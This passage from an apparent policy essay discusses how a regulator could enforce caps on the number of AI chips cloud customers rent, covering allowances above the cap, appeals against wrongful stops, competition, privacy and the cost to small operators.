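None of these checks has a track record with limits on cloud customers. The logs and test requests need little new technology and could start first. Matching power readings to allocation records across a large data center is the least certain to work, because ordinary variation in power use might hide a moderate breach.

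### Allowances above the cap

A cap of 1,000 chips would be far too low for OpenAI and for many ordinary companies that run finished models. The scheme therefore needs a way to grant larger allowances, and for the largest customers the operator would have to enforce that allowance instead of the 1,000-chip cap.

Futures markets have a working procedure for granting exemptions from position limits. A flour mill that buys wheat futures to protect itself against rising prices can exceed the limits because the excess offsets a risk in its business. Exchanges can approve some exemptions themselves, subject to CFTC review, and traders have to reapply every year. Exchanges earn fees from trading, so they have some of the same conflict of interest as cloud operators.

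The operator could collect the application and check the facts it knows, such as the customer's identity and past use, but the regulator should make the decision. Otherwise an operator could approve a partner's application and reject a rival's. The application should state which models the customer will run or train, how many chips it needs, from which operators, and for how long.

Operators can check much of this evidence with simple arithmetic. Suppose a company answers 10 million questions a day with a model of 405 billion parameters. On the assumptions used earlier, each answer takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP and the chips reach 10% of their peak speed. The service then needs about 930 H100s on average, which amounts to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days if the chips are counted as running at peak speed. Demand at busy hours might be twice the average, so an allowance of 2,000 chips and 3 × 10^24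 FLOP would be reasonable, but a request for 10,000 chips would need a better explanation.

A customer who wants a higher allowance for training should have to meet whatever rules apply to the model, such as notifying the government or submitting safety tests. Heim and colleagues would also consider a developer's track record, with stricter oversight for those who have repeatedly taken risks.

Allowances should expire, because a permanent one would outlast the customer's reason for it and better algorithms would make it more generous every year. Six months is probably long enough for a stable service, and a training allowance could end with the run it covers. The regulator also needs a deadline, because a start-up can fail while waiting for a decision. One solution is to approve requests for up to 3,000 chips automatically if the regulator hasn't objected within 30 days, and to require explicit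 approval for larger ones.

### When the operator stops the wrong customer

Mistakes are inevitable. The operator might merge two unrelated companies with similar names, count returned chips twice, or treat an investor as the owner of a company it doesn't control. Heim and colleagues want "a process for appeal and corrective action" to accompany any enforcement powers. It could work like this:

1. The operator tells the customer which limit it has reached and which accounts and chips it counted.
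2. The customer can dispute the count. The operator corrects plain errors within a day.
3. If they still disagree, the regulator decides within a week, with a further appeal to an independent panel or a court.
4. If the customer was right, the operator restores the lost allowance and credits any payment for machines the customer couldn't use.

A customer's size should determine whether it may continue during the appeal. In three days, a customer with 1,000 chips uses about a quarter of its monthly allowance, and the operator can deduct that usage later if the appeal fails. A customer with 50,000 chips would perform 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in the same time, more than the EU's threshold. Large customers should keep only enough chips for essential services until the regulator decides.

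If operators were liable for every chip over the cap but not for wrongly stopping a customer, they would refuse doubtful requests, and small customers without a known owner or a negotiator would suffer most. Requiring credits for wrongly stopped customers gives operators a reason to avoid overcounting as well as undercounting.

### Competition

Many AI developers rent compute from a company that also builds competing models. An operator could use a cap as an excuse to hold back a rival, and the rival couldn't avoid this by switching operators if a shared ledger counted its chips at every operator. The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers in January 2024, before any such cap existed.

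One partial solution is to give the operator no discretion over the cap. The regulator sets the limit and the exceptions, and the operator's own laboratory is subject to the same rules. Heim and colleagues also suggest limiting the closest partnerships between cloud providers and AI laboratories, including through antitrust law, since many industries already restrict how the owner of a platform may compete on it.

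An operator could still refuse customers under a cap, because a cap sets a maximum and doesn't oblige anyone to sell. Google could still tell a rival that it had no capacity, as it reportedly told Meta, and the rival would have trouble proving otherwise. The operator should log whether each large refusal was due to the legal cap, a shortage or a commercial decision. An antitrust authority could then compare refusals blamed on a shortage with the log of idle chips, and check whether the operator's own laboratory received machines the same week.

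Allowances create a second problem for competition. The regulator would examine today's leading developers first and perhaps give them 100,000 chips each, while a newcomer would be limited to 1,000 until the regulator approved its application. Deadlines and published criteria would narrow the gap, but established companies would still have more lawyers and a longer track record. However, a cap on the biggest renters would free chips for everyone else, which could help smaller customers by easing prices. CoreWeave reported that prices for its older chips rose by 30% to 50% in a single quarter.

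### Privacy

The operator's log contains no code or data, but it is commercially sensitive for the same reason as the shared ledger. Heim and colleagues recommend confidential computing to protect customers from both operators and governments, but it doesn't solve this problem because it hides the workload but not the number of chips.

Foreign customers also worry that governments could get their data through cloud providers. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services, and US surveillance orders in 2022 that covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements for transferring personal data to the United States. A French company might well refuse to let an American operator report its compute use to the US government.

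Heim and colleagues suggest that operators report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, and that they report a close ally's customers to those customers' own government. Both rules fit a cap well. The regulator can hold the hourly fingerprints but open the entries behind them only for an audit or a dispute, and the operator can delete entries once the longest counting period and the time for appeals have passed. An auditor would still see some customers' figures, so auditors need strict secrecy rules and should not work for competing developers.

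### The burden on smaller firms

Heim and colleagues expect their oversight scheme to have little effect on competition because it covers only customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That reasoning doesn't apply to a cap as low as the one in the example. Holding 1,000 H100s for 30 days costs about $3.6 million at $5 per chip-hour, and many mid-sized companies spend that much. A higher cap would spare them but would also let more customers train models the regulator wants to prevent.

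Most small customers would notice little, since someone with eight chips would only have to give a name and a matching payment method. Small operators would have a harder time, because much of the cost of software, identity checks and audits doesn't depend on size. If these cost $500,000 a year, they would take a little over 1% of the most an operator with 1,000 H100s could earn at $5 per chip-hour, but about 18% for a university that rents out 64 chips.

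An operator with fewer than 1,000 chips can't on its own let a customer exceed the example concurrency cap, so the regulator could excuse it from regular audits and require only that it report its customers to the shared ledger, using software the regulator could supply. Occasional test requests would still be necessary, because otherwise customers who wanted to avoid the count would seek out these operators.
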